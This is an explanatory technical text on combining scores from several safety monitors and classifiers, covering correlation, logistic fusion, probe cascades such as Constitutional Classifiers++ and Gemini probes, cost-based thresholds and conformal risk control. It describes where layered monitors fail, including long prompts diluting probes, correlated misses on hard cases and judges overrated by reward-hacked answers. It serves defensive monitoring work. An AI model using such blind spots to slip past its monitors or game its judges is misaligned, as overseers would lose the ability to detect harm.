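Noisy-OR suits problems where any one of several faults is enough to make the whole item harmful. An email can be dangerous because of its link, its forged sender or its wording, and harmless wording doesn't make a malicious link safe. Averaging the three scores would let two low scores pull down a high one.

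Ismail, Ibrahim and Mahmoud (2026), in *A Hybrid, Multi-Layered Pipeline for Phishing and Threat Classification*, use a calibrated noisy-OR to combine scores for an email's links, its header and its text. Within the link score they apply the maximum rule, so an email is as suspicious as its worst link. On a benchmark of 10,677 emails, the combination had an F1 of 0.914 and did better than the simpler rules they tried. It raised false alarms on 3.6% of real spam messages held out from training. (Spam counts as a false alarm here because the system distinguishes unwanted advertising from phishing.)

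The researchers call this result preliminary. The benchmark used stand-ins for the link and header scores instead of the working system's output, and the threshold still needs adjusting on real traffic. They also say that no public collection of phishing emails has live links and full headers, so they could not check the fusion weights without circular reasoning.

Calibration matters more for noisy-OR than for an average, because small errors in the inputs accumulate. If three channels each give a harmless email 5%, the average is 5% but noisy-OR gives 14%, or 40% with ten such channels. Such errors are easy to introduce by accident. Ismail and colleagues' training data for the text model had a target phishing share of 40%, compared with about 5% in real inboxes, so the model's raw probabilities would be too high without a base-rate correction.

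Even with calibrated inputs, noisy-OR is wrong if the channels estimate the same event. If three monitors each output the base rate of 0.1%, their scores provide no evidence of harm, but noisy-OR combines them into 0.3%. That figure is correct only if each monitor covers a separate kind of harm that occurs in one exchange in 1,000. The labels used to calibrate each channel should therefore record the specific fault it detects, such as a malicious link, rather than whether the email was dangerous for any reason.

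## Dependence between models and learned fusion

An operator with labelled cases can fit a fusion model, which takes several scores and returns one probability. Fixed pooling rules assume how much evidence the separate models share, but a fitted fusion model adjusts for the overlap according to how strongly the scores are correlated.

### How correlation weakens joint evidence

Suppose the scores of two monitors, s₁ and s₂, follow normal distributions with a variance of 1. Each score averages 0 for benign exchanges and d for harmful ones, and within each group the two scores have a correlation of ρ. The joint likelihood ratio, P(s₁, s₂ | harm) / P(s₁, s₂ | no harm), follows in three steps:

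1. If both scores have mean m, the logarithm of their joint density is a constant minus [(s₁ − m)² − 2ρ(s₁ − m)(s₂ − m) + (s₂ − m)²] / [2(1 − ρ²)].
2. Subtracting the value at m = 0 from the value at m = d cancels the constant and every term without d. This leaves d(1 − ρ)(s₁ + s₂ − d) / (1 − ρ²).
3. Since 1 − ρ² = (1 − ρ)(1 + ρ), the result simplifies to

log LR = d(s₁ + s₂ − d) / (1 + ρ).

Each monitor alone has a log-likelihood ratio of d(s − d/2), so the two add up to d(s₁ + s₂ − d). Adding them, which is the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios, is correct only when ρ is zero. Otherwise each log-likelihood ratio must be multiplied by 1/(1 + ρ), which falls to one half when the second monitor is a copy of the first (ρ = 1).

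In the table, d = 2 and the base rate is 1 in 1,000. The second and third columns are for an exchange that scores 3 on both monitors. The last column gives the share of all harmful exchanges that the two monitors together catch when the threshold flags 0.1% of benign ones.

| Correlation | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,981 | 75% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 470 | 32% | 27% |
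| 0.6 | 148 | 13% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 67 | 6% | 15% |
| 1 (a copy) | 55 | 5% | 14% |

In this symmetric case, correlation doesn't change the ranking, because s₁ + s₂ puts exchanges in the same order for any ρ. An operator who wrongly assumes independence can still review the right exchanges, but the stated probability would be 75% when the correct figure is 13%.

Each additional monitor helps less than the one before. If k monitors are equally accurate and every pair has correlation ρ, they are equivalent to k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) credits this formula to Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. With ρ = 0.6, ten monitors are equivalent to 1.56 independent ones, and adding more cannot raise that above 1.67.

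The formulas use the correlation within each group, harmful or benign. Two monitors that both detect harm have correlated scores across a mixed dataset even if their errors are uncorrelated. With d = 2, ρ = 0 and equal numbers of harmful and benign exchanges, the correlation over the whole dataset is 0.5. An operator who used 0.5 as ρ would discount the evidence by a third when no discount is needed.

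Discarding all but one of the overlapping sources can also be a mistake. Shao and colleagues built artificial problems in which two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. When a source's three reports agree, they are worth 3 independent reports if their errors are uncorrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1 if they are copies. They then told language models to count each source only once. With uncorrelated reports, Claude Opus 5.5 followed the instruction exactly, and its mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. The instruction raised Claude Haiku 5.5's error by 0.030 with uncorrelated reports and lowered it by 0.030 with copies.

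### The Neyman-Pearson lemma

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, of all rules that flag at most a given share of benign cases, none catches more harm than flagging the cases with the highest joint likelihood ratios. Flagging a particular pair of scores adds P(scores | harm) to the share of harmful cases caught and P(scores | no harm) to the share of benign cases flagged. The operator should therefore start with the pairs for which the first is largest relative to the second, and continue until the share of benign cases flagged reaches the limit.

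The proof compares the likelihood-ratio rule, with threshold t, to any rival rule that raises no more false alarms:

1. Cases that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags have ratios of at least t. The share of harm among them is at least t times the share of benign cases.
2. Cases that only the rival flags have ratios of at most t. The share of harm among them is at most t times the share of benign cases.
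3. The rival raises no more false alarms in total, so the benign share in step 2 is no larger than in step 1. The rival therefore gains no more harm than it gives up.

A threshold on the joint ratio can catch far more harmful exchanges than a separate threshold for each monitor. With the two independent monitors from the table and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, flagging any exchange that exceeds either monitor's threshold catches 19% of harmful exchanges, while a threshold on the joint ratio catches 40%. Separate thresholds miss exchanges that score moderately high on both monitors.

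The lemma does not depend on the base rate, because the base rate multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor. However, the guarantee applies to the true densities, which the operator has to estimate.

### Estimating joint densities from few harmful cases

Dividing each monitor's scores into ten bins gives 1,000 combinations for three monitors. With fifty harmful cases, at least 950 of these combinations would contain no harmful cases, and the estimated likelihood ratio there would be zero or undefined. If the scores are assumed to be jointly normal within each group, k monitors require estimating only k means and k(k + 1)/2 variances and covariances per group, or 9 numbers for three monitors and 65 for ten.

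Even one correlation is hard to estimate from a small sample. If 30 cases show a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.79. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.31 gives a likelihood ratio of about 460 and a 31% probability of harm, while 0.79 gives a ratio of about 87 and a probability of 8%. Benign cases are plentiful, but the correlation among them may differ from the correlation among harmful cases.

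Density-based fusion has done well in biometrics, where systems combine scores from fingerprints, faces and other traits. *Likelihood ratio based biometric score fusion* (2008), by Karthik Nandakumar and colleagues, models the scores with Gaussian mixtures (weighted sums of normal distributions) and thresholds the resulting likelihood ratio. The method can handle correlated scores, arbitrary scales and scores that take only a few values, such as a suspicion rating from 1 to 10. It performed consistently well on three databases compared with common alternatives. But biometric researchers can collect many genuine matches by scanning volunteers twice, and there is no equally easy way to collect real harmful exchanges.

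### Logistic fusion

Logistic fusion avoids estimating densities by fitting the log-odds of harm directly:

log-odds of harm = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_k·x_k.

Each x is one monitor's score, preferably converted to a log-likelihood ratio, and the operator chooses b and the weights to minimise the log loss on labelled cases. Three monitors require fitting four numbers. In the example with normal distributions, this formula is exactly right. For ρ = 0.6 and raw scores, the best weights are d/(1 + ρ) = 1.25 each, so fitting the regression accounts for the overlap without a separate estimate of ρ.

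Speaker recognition researchers adopted the method early. Pigeon, Druyts and Verlinde, in *Applying logistic regression to the fusion of the NIST'99 1-speaker submissions*, used it to combine entries to a 1999 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute. *Fusion of heterogeneous speaker recognition systems in the STBU submission* (Brümmer, Burget and colleagues, 2007) describes a later system that combined ten recognisers from four institutions to judge whether two telephone recordings had the same speaker. On English recordings, the best single recogniser had an equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 3.44%. Fusion reduced this to 2.32%. Several of the recognisers were very similar, but leaving out any one of them made the results significantly worse.

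#### Intercept and base rate

If the inputs are accurate log-likelihood ratios, the fitted intercept b is close to the prior log-odds of the labelled set, so it needs the same base-rate correction as a calibration map. Brümmer and colleagues build this correction into the loss. They average the loss over positive and negative cases separately, weight the two averages by a chosen base rate, and add that base rate's log-odds to the fused score inside the loss. The fused score is then a log-likelihood ratio, whatever the mix of positive and negative cases in the training set.

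A score of this kind lets the operator calculate a threshold from the weight given to each type of error. The 2006 evaluation assumed that 1% of pairs matched and weighted a miss ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of log 99 − log 10, or 2.29.

*Application-independent evaluation of speaker detection* (Brümmer and du Preez, 2006) splits the log-likelihood-ratio cost into one part for poor discrimination and another for poor calibration. The fused system's cost over all the 2006 recordings was 0.198, of which 0.046 came from poor calibration. Brümmer and colleagues had fitted the weights on 2005 recordings. They thought that further work on fusion was unlikely to fix the problem and that the recognisers themselves needed to cope better with changes in the data. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), software for fitting and evaluating fusion models, includes plots that help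 users judge whether they have enough data for calibration.

#### Interpreting and restricting the weights

When the inputs are log-likelihood ratios, a weight of 1 counts a monitor's evidence in full and a weight of 0 drops it. The weights do not measure how good each monitor is. For example, if two monitors are copies, any two weights that add up to 1 fit equally well, so a fit could give one copy 0.9 and the other 0.1.

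Weights can be negative. Suppose one monitor separates the groups by 2 and another by only 1, with ρ = 0.6. The best weights on their raw scores are then 2.19 and −0.31. The weaker score mostly reflects errors it shares with the stronger one, so subtracting some of it cancels part of those errors. This raises the share of harm caught at a 0.1% false-alarm rate only from 13.8% to 14.1%. But a high score from the weaker monitor now lowers the probability of harm, which would be wrong if the correlation disappeared on new data. Requiring every weight to be zero or more removes this risk and, in this example, reduces the share caught by only 0.3 percentage points.

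With few harmful cases, a fit can also produce very large weights, just as Platt scaling can produce too steep a slope. Regularisation, a common remedy, adds a penalty such as λ·Σwᵢ² to the loss. This pulls the weights towards zero, where the fused score doesn't depend on any monitor. It is often more sensible to penalise the distance from a pooling rule's weights, with a term such as λ·Σ(wᵢ − 1/k)². The result then stays close to the pooling rule when there are few labels, and the data determine the weights once there are many.

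#### Missing scores

A monitor may fail to return a score. Brümmer and colleagues first calibrated each recogniser separately, then entered a log-likelihood ratio of zero wherever a score was missing. Zero correctly represents no evidence, but the other monitors keep weights that are right only when every score is present. In the two-monitor example with ρ = 0.6, each log-likelihood ratio has a weight of 0.625. If only one monitor returns a score, and it is 3, the fused likelihood ratio is 12 when it should be 55. Fitting a separate model for each set of available monitors corrects this, if there are enough labels.

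Density-based fusion can handle missing scores by using the joint density of the scores that are present. Nandakumar, Jain and Ross extend likelihood-ratio fusion in this direction, for systems that identify people by searching a database when some scores are missing. Neither approach is safe if scores are missing for a reason related to harm, for example because a monitor times out on very long prompts and attackers favour them.

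#### Labels that the component models have not seen

Fusion weights, like a calibration map, must be fitted on cases that the component models were not trained on. Brümmer and colleagues therefore reserved the 2005 recordings for testing, calibration and fusion. A probe that has memorised its training cases would separate them almost perfectly, and the regression would give it nearly all the weight. If labelled cases are scarce, the operator can split them into five parts, train the probe on four and score the fifth, and repeat until every case has a score from a version of the probe that was not trained on it.

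#### Comparison with density-based fusion

Logistic fusion needs fewer labels than a density model because it has fewer parameters, but it assumes that the log-odds are linear in the scores. This assumption fails if the correlation between scores differs between harmful and benign cases, since the true log-likelihood ratio then includes squares and products of the scores. It also fails if moderate scores are more suspicious than extreme ones. A density model can represent both patterns, but with few harmful cases its errors are largest where the densities are smallest, which often includes the high scores on which an operator acts.

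### When a fixed rule does as well

Learned weights help most when the monitors differ greatly in quality. Suppose one monitor separates the groups by 2, the correlation is 0.3, and the operator allows 0.1% false alarms. If a second monitor separates the groups by 1.5, the best weights catch 19.0% of harm and adding the raw scores catches 17.9%. Small errors in the fitted weights could cancel that advantage. If the second monitor separates the groups by only 0.5, the best weights catch 13.8% and adding the raw scores catches 6.2%, so even roughly estimated weights should do better than a plain sum.

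Experiments comparing learned fusion with simpler methods have had mixed results. NIST's *Studies of Biometric Fusion* (2006) cites a test on faces, fingerprints and signatures in which a trained support vector machine had a lower equal error rate than the sum of normalised scores. On Yelp reviews, Shin and Sala's learned weights had less than half the error of a plain mean. But two 2026 studies of language models found little or no benefit from more elaborate combinations.

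Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, who works for a legal AI company, studied cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Language models gave each paragraph of a case's facts a probability that the court had found a violation. Paragraphs of one case often describe the same events, so multiplying their likelihood ratios counts some evidence twice. Saka therefore also tried damping, which shrinks the evidence from each paragraph. In one case with nine paragraphs, where the court did find a violation, the methods gave these results:

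| Method | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|
| Product of likelihood ratios | 12.1% |
| Light damping | 28.6% |
| Total log-likelihood ratio divided by √9 | 68.8% |
| Mean of the paragraph scores | 79.1% |

Dividing by the square root of the number of paragraphs is correct if every pair has a correlation of 0.25, according to the formula for k equally correlated monitors. Saka chose this divisor without measuring the correlation. By contrast, *Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (2026) discounts sources more heavily when they are more correlated.

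Damping may also have helped in this case by shrinking misleading evidence. The base rate of violations was 89.8%, so the calculation treated a paragraph with a score of 70% as evidence against a violation. Damping reduced the effect of that evidence and moved the answer back towards 89.8%.

On a balanced sample of 200 cases, the full set of fusion methods raised Claude Opus 4.8's calibration error from 15.8% to 45.7%, while the mean of the same paragraph scores had an error of 16.0%. Saka attributes the increase to applying the 89.8% base rate to a sample in which only half the cases were violations. Fusion did not improve the ranking of cases either. On the full 1,000 cases, with a word-frequency model scoring the paragraphs, damping reduced the Brier score from 0.222 to 0.198, but the mean did better, at 0.111. Predicting 89.8% for every case would have done better still, at 0.092.

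After Saka removed the worst of the fusion methods, the fused scores flagged about 87% of would-be errors for review by a lawyer, compared with 68% for the language models' direct answers. But they also flagged 79% of all cases, compared with 41% to 49% for the direct answers.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared six ways of combining five learned judges. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and each method picked the answer with the highest combined score. The plain mean picked a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, the best single judge for 7.5%, and weights based on the correlations between the judges' errors for 10.8%. None of the differences from the plain mean was statistically clear, but with 120 problems and so few correct answers, the test could have missed a real gain of several percentage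 points.

### Errors that every judge shares

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so even the best combination missed most of its chances. Errors shared by all the judges can cause such failures. Afrin and Shihab divide each judge's error into a part common to all judges, c, and an individual part, u. The average of J judges then has an error variance of

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

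Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Suppose reply A deserves a 7 and reply B a 5, but every judge overrates B by 3 because it sounds confident. The average scores are 7 for A and 8 for B, so B wins, and no judge scores A higher. If the judges had overrated both replies by 3, A would have won. A shared error changes the winner only when it differs between replies.

Disagreement between judges depends only on their individual errors, so it can't be used to detect an error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone cannot identify the shared error. In the example, the judges would give exactly the same scores if B really deserved an 8. Finding the shared error requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a program's test results.

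Searching through more replies makes shared errors more harmful, because the highest score increasingly goes to a reply that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judges have no overall bias on a prompt and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the winner among K replies is at most √(2v·log K), where v is the variance of the judges' averaged error. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the limit for 32 replies is then 2.1, compared with 1.3 for four independent judges. Adding an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would lower the limit only from 2.1 to 2.0.

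The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge. They prove that independent noise in such a reference looks exactly like an error shared by all the judges being tested.

### How often two detectors miss the same case

Correlation also affects yes-or-no verdicts. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss a share of

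p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

The second term is the covariance of the two misses. Suppose one detector misses 10% of harmful cases and another misses 20%. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 2%, so the weaker detector catches four-fifths of the cases the stronger one misses. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, they jointly miss 8%, and the weaker detector catches only one-fifth of those cases. The relative effect is larger for very accurate detectors. Two detectors that each miss 1% would jointly miss 0.01% if their misses were independent, but 0.31% with a correlation of 0.3.

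*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out two limits to this formula. The formula assumes that both detectors see the same input, which may not hold if an earlier safeguard alters what a later one receives. The correlation can also reach 1 only if both detectors have the same miss rate. With miss rates of 10% and 20%, its maximum is 0.67, so operators should be careful when comparing correlations between different pairs of detectors.

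Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven layered safeguards and found no pair whose failures were distinguishably more diverse than the study's baseline. The estimates were imprecise, and much of the overlap in failures reflected some cases being harder than others.

Two detectors' misses can be strongly correlated just because some cases are harder than others. Suppose 90% of harmful cases are easy and each detector misses 2% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each detector misses 60% of them. Suppose also that the detectors' misses are independent within each group.

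| Harmful cases | Each detector misses | Both miss | Correlation of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 0.04% | 0 |
| Hard | 60% | 36% | 0 |
| All | 7.8% | 3.6% | 0.42 |

An operator who tested only easy cases would find no correlation and expect the pair to miss one harmful case in 2,500. If attackers then sent only hard cases, the pair would miss more than one in three. The operator could not have predicted this from the mixed set's correlation of 0.42 either, because each model's miss rate changes with the mix of cases.

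With three or more detectors, pairwise correlations don't determine how often all of them miss the same case, even on a fixed set of cases. If three detectors each miss half of the cases and no pair's misses are correlated, the share of cases missed by all three could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. The operator has to count joint misses directly, on cases as hard as those expected in use.

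## Combined scores in deployed safety monitoring

A probe can score every token that a chatbot reads or writes, so operators usually combine scores across the tokens of an exchange and then across models. If the result exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to reply or escalates the exchange to a monitor that uses more compute.

### From token scores to one score per exchange

The simplest rules for combining token scores take the average or the highest score. Others smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens before taking the highest. In an invented example, a text has 1,000 tokens, and all but a few have a logit of −4.

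| Rule | Ten tokens in a row have a logit of 3 | One token has a logit of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −3.93 | −3.99 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Exponential moving average (half the new logit plus half the previous average), then maximum | 2.99 | −0.50 |
| Mean of each window of ten tokens, then maximum | 3.00 | −3.30 |

The mean barely changes when ten tokens look harmful, and the maximum is the same for one stray token as for ten. The two smoothed rules give these texts different scores.

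The best rule depends on what the probe is meant to detect. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations where a language model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as medical advice. Averages over all tokens did best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. The maximum did almost as well on one medical dataset, where single words may have been enough to identify high stakes.

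Like checking a conversation after every turn, taking a maximum gives longer texts more chances to raise a false alarm. If each of n harmless scores crosses it independently with probability p, at least one does so with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the example of independent scores that each have a 5% false-alarm rate. If any one score can raise the alarm, the combined rate is 22.6% with five scores, 40.1% with ten and 64.2% with 20. Scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent, but if each token has a false-alarm rate of p, the rate for a text of n tokens is always between p and n times p. A rate of one in a million per token therefore gives at most 0.1% for a text of 1,000 tokens, while for 900,000 independent tokens it gives 59%.

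Google DeepMind ran into this problem with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained most of their probes on short prompts and chose the thresholds on short prompts, then tested the probes on both short and long prompts. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Classifier | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
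|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, moving average then maximum | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum after training | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe over windows of ten tokens, then maximum | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

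On long prompts, the two probes that averaged over the whole text missed most attacks, while two of the three that took a maximum raised many false alarms. The probe with ten-token windows missed few attacks and raised few false alarms. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

An attention probe takes a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights, but a long text can still dilute the signal from harmful tokens. If ten harmful tokens each have 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, they make up 91% of the total weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 1% in a text of a million. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe missed 88% of attacks on long inputs and raised no false alarms, although they write that attention probes trigger too often on such inputs.

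### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block exchanges that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a version that protects the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works as follows:

1. A linear probe reads the model's activations and gives each token a logit, and a moving average smooths the logits.
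2. If the smoothed logit crosses a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a separate classifier, a language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the classifier's logit.
4. If the sum crosses another threshold, the system refuses.

Anthropic tested the system from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 in a shadow deployment, which scores real traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

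The weights add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of log-odds, as in a logarithmic pool. A probe logit of 2.0 and a classifier logit of 3.48 give 2.67, which would be a probability of 94% if both logits were calibrated. The logits don't need to be calibrated, because Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold by refusal rate. In their experiments, they chose thresholds at which each system refused 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. Doubling both weights would double the threshold and flag the same exchanges, so only the ratio of the weights matters. That ratio must also compensate for any difference in scale between the probe's logits and the classifier's.

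Anthropic's training method is another reason not to read the probe's logit as log-odds. Each training exchange has a single label, even if the harm begins halfway through. If the same harmless opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless exchanges, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the logits over 16 tokens and give more weight in the loss to positions where the probe is most confident of harm. Treating the opening as harmless then adds little to the loss, while a confident false alarm adds a lot. This suits a system in which a single score above the threshold blocks the rest of the reply, and it reduced the share of successful attacks in tests. But the weighted loss no longer pushes the logit towards the true log-odds of harm.

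Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier worked better than combining that classifier with a smaller one. Cunningham and colleagues tested both pairs on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract harmful information. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku-based classifier was lower than the correlation between the two classifiers, which suggests that the probe shares fewer of the Haiku-based classifier's errors than the smaller classifier does. Because every exchange was a harmful attempt, the result doesn't show how much false alarms overlap on ordinary traffic.

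In this exploratory comparison, Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights to minimise successful attacks on the test set, so every pair looks better than it would on new attacks. The effect is probably small, because each pair has only one weight to tune and equal weights were nearly optimal for combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier.

The table compares the final system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

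| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for inputs and outputs | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

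The final system clearly needs much less computation. The gain in robustness is less certain, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is statistically compatible with a true rate above five in 569,000. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for a system published in 2025, but two earlier systems in their table refused less traffic than the final one.

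### Which cases the expensive model sees

A cascade can't catch harm that its low-compute first monitor misses. If a probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and the higher-compute second model catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Operators therefore set the escalation threshold low, since a false alarm at the first stage only uses some extra compute.

Escalation also changes the base rate of harm. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe escalates 95% of harmful exchanges and 5.5% of all exchanges. About one in 580 escalated exchanges is then harmful. To convert the score from the model that reviews escalated exchanges into a probability, an operator should fit the calibration map on those exchanges.

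McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes weren't accurate enough to use alone where false alarms affect users. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes cases, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. But the probe used about a million times less compute than some of the language models it matched, so they also tested cascades of the two. Their cascade sends the cases closest to the median probe score to a language model, then averages the two scores. Paired with a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe did as well as that model alone while sending it only 40% of cases. Pairing the probe with the strongest language model came close to that model's best performance but didn't exceed it, and used much less compute.

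McKenzie and colleagues centred the band on the median probe score because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 did not reliably mark the uncertain cases. The median worked because half of the cases in each test set were high-stakes. In ordinary traffic, where harm is rare, the median exchange is clearly harmless, and a band around it would miss nearly all the uncertain cases. An operator should centre the band on the threshold for action instead. Averaging the probe's and the language model's scores also assumes that the two use similar scales, as McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge.

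Google's cascade avoids the problem of scale by never adding the scores. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score:

- **At or below the lower threshold**, the prompt passes.
- **Between the thresholds**, a language model decides.
- **At or above the upper threshold**, the system flags the prompt.

The language model can return a yes or no, but its answer replaces the probe's evidence in the middle band and can't correct the probe's confident mistakes. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting still beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best settings using test data, so the real advantage may be smaller. Their results informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

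*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) uses held-out data to set an escalation threshold that guarantees either a maximum number of calls to the expensive model or a minimum level of safety. The method can decide whether to escalate each case on its own, whereas selecting the cases nearest the median requires scores for a whole batch.

Combining a probe with another monitor does not always help. Gao tested learned fusion on McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes data, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5%. A monitor based on the words in the text caught 38% of high-stakes cases, a probe caught 50%, and the two together caught 64%. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools, the same kind of combination caught one of 38 unsafe cases, while the probe and the text-based monitor each caught two.

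### Setting a threshold from costs

An operator who has a calibrated probability of harm, p, can calculate when to act. Acting on a harmless exchange incurs the cost of a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × false-alarm cost. The expected cost of doing nothing is p × miss cost. Acting is cheaper when

p > false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost).

The threshold depends on the action. These costs are invented:

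| Action | False-alarm cost | Miss cost | Act when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask another model | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01% |
| Refuse to reply | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Suspend the account | 50 | 100 | 33% |

The formula assumes that acting prevents the harm completely. If acting prevents only half of it, the operator should halve the miss cost, which raises the threshold.

When harmful exchanges are rare, most of a monitor's flags can be wrong even if the monitor is accurate. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 80% of harmful exchanges while flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million exchanges, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 7.4% of its flags are right. If the monitor instead caught 43% of harm with a 1% false-alarm rate, as in McKenzie and colleagues' test, only about 0.4% of its flags would be right.

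By the costs in the table, a 7.4% probability of harm would justify refusing to reply but not suspending an account. However, 7.4% is an average over all flagged exchanges. Those just above the threshold have a lower probability of harm, possibly below 1%, and refusing to reply to them would have a higher expected cost than replying. The operator therefore has to estimate the probability at the threshold as well as the average above it.

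Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds that minimised 50 times the false-alarm rate plus five times the miss rate on validation prompts, which amounts to flagging a prompt when its likelihood ratio exceeds 10. Although the false-alarm rate has the larger weight, this rule can still treat a single miss as worse than a single false alarm, because harmless prompts are far more common than attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, the weights imply that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 is, they imply that it is only about ten times as bad. An operator who copies the weights without considering the base rate is therefore also copying an assumption about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm.

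### Conformal risk control

Some operators would rather limit an error rate than put a price on each error. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that keeps the average of some loss below a limit α. The loss must be bounded and must only rise, or only fall, as the threshold increases. To limit missed harm, the operator scores n harmful calibration cases and picks the highest threshold for which

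(number of calibration cases missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 51 harmful cases and a limit of 5%, the threshold is the second-lowest score among the 51, so the monitor misses one of them. By the same argument as for conformal p-values, it then misses a new harmful case with a probability of at most 2/52, or 3.8%. If it missed two of the 51, this bound would be 3/52, or 5.8%, which exceeds the limit.

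Hasan (2026), in *CRC-Screen*, applies the method to orders for synthetic DNA, which suppliers screen for dangerous proteins. The system combines three signals:

- the similarity of the protein's sequence to known toxins
- a hazard rating from five language models that read a public description of the protein, leaving out the highest and lowest ratings
- the similarity of the description to groups of descriptions of known toxins

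A logistic fusion model with no negative weights combines the signals. Conformal risk control then sets the threshold with a 5% limit on misses.

Hasan tested the system on ten families of organisms, such as pit vipers, leaving each family's toxins out of training and calibration in turn. The system missed none of the 138 toxins and wrongly flagged one of 276 harmless proteins. Sequence similarity alone needed a threshold so low that it flagged every harmless protein. The other two signals made no errors without sequence similarity, and adding it raised the average false-flag rate to 0.5%. Sequence similarity is probably more useful when the toxin comes from a family already in the system's data.

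These results are encouraging but come from a small test with one random seed. Some families had as few as five toxins, and catching all five is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 45%. The prompt to the language models also named some well-known toxins, which may have helped when their families were left out. Toxins made up a third of the sample but are far rarer among real orders, so at the same false-flag rate, most flags in practice would probably be wrong.

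Schirmer and colleagues use conformal risk control to set the single threshold of their online monitor. They calculate the loss once per complete text, so the limit on false alarms already accounts for the monitor's many chances to raise one during that text. The method can limit misses instead, unlike the sequential tests they compare it with. But with a single threshold, fixing one error rate also determines the other.

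As with conformal p-values, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps within the limit for, say, 95% of calibration sets. The table shows the smallest number of calibration cases each version needs to set a threshold. The last column uses Gao's formula, ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α), rounded up.

| Limit on the error rate | Guarantee on average | Guarantee with 95% confidence |
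|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
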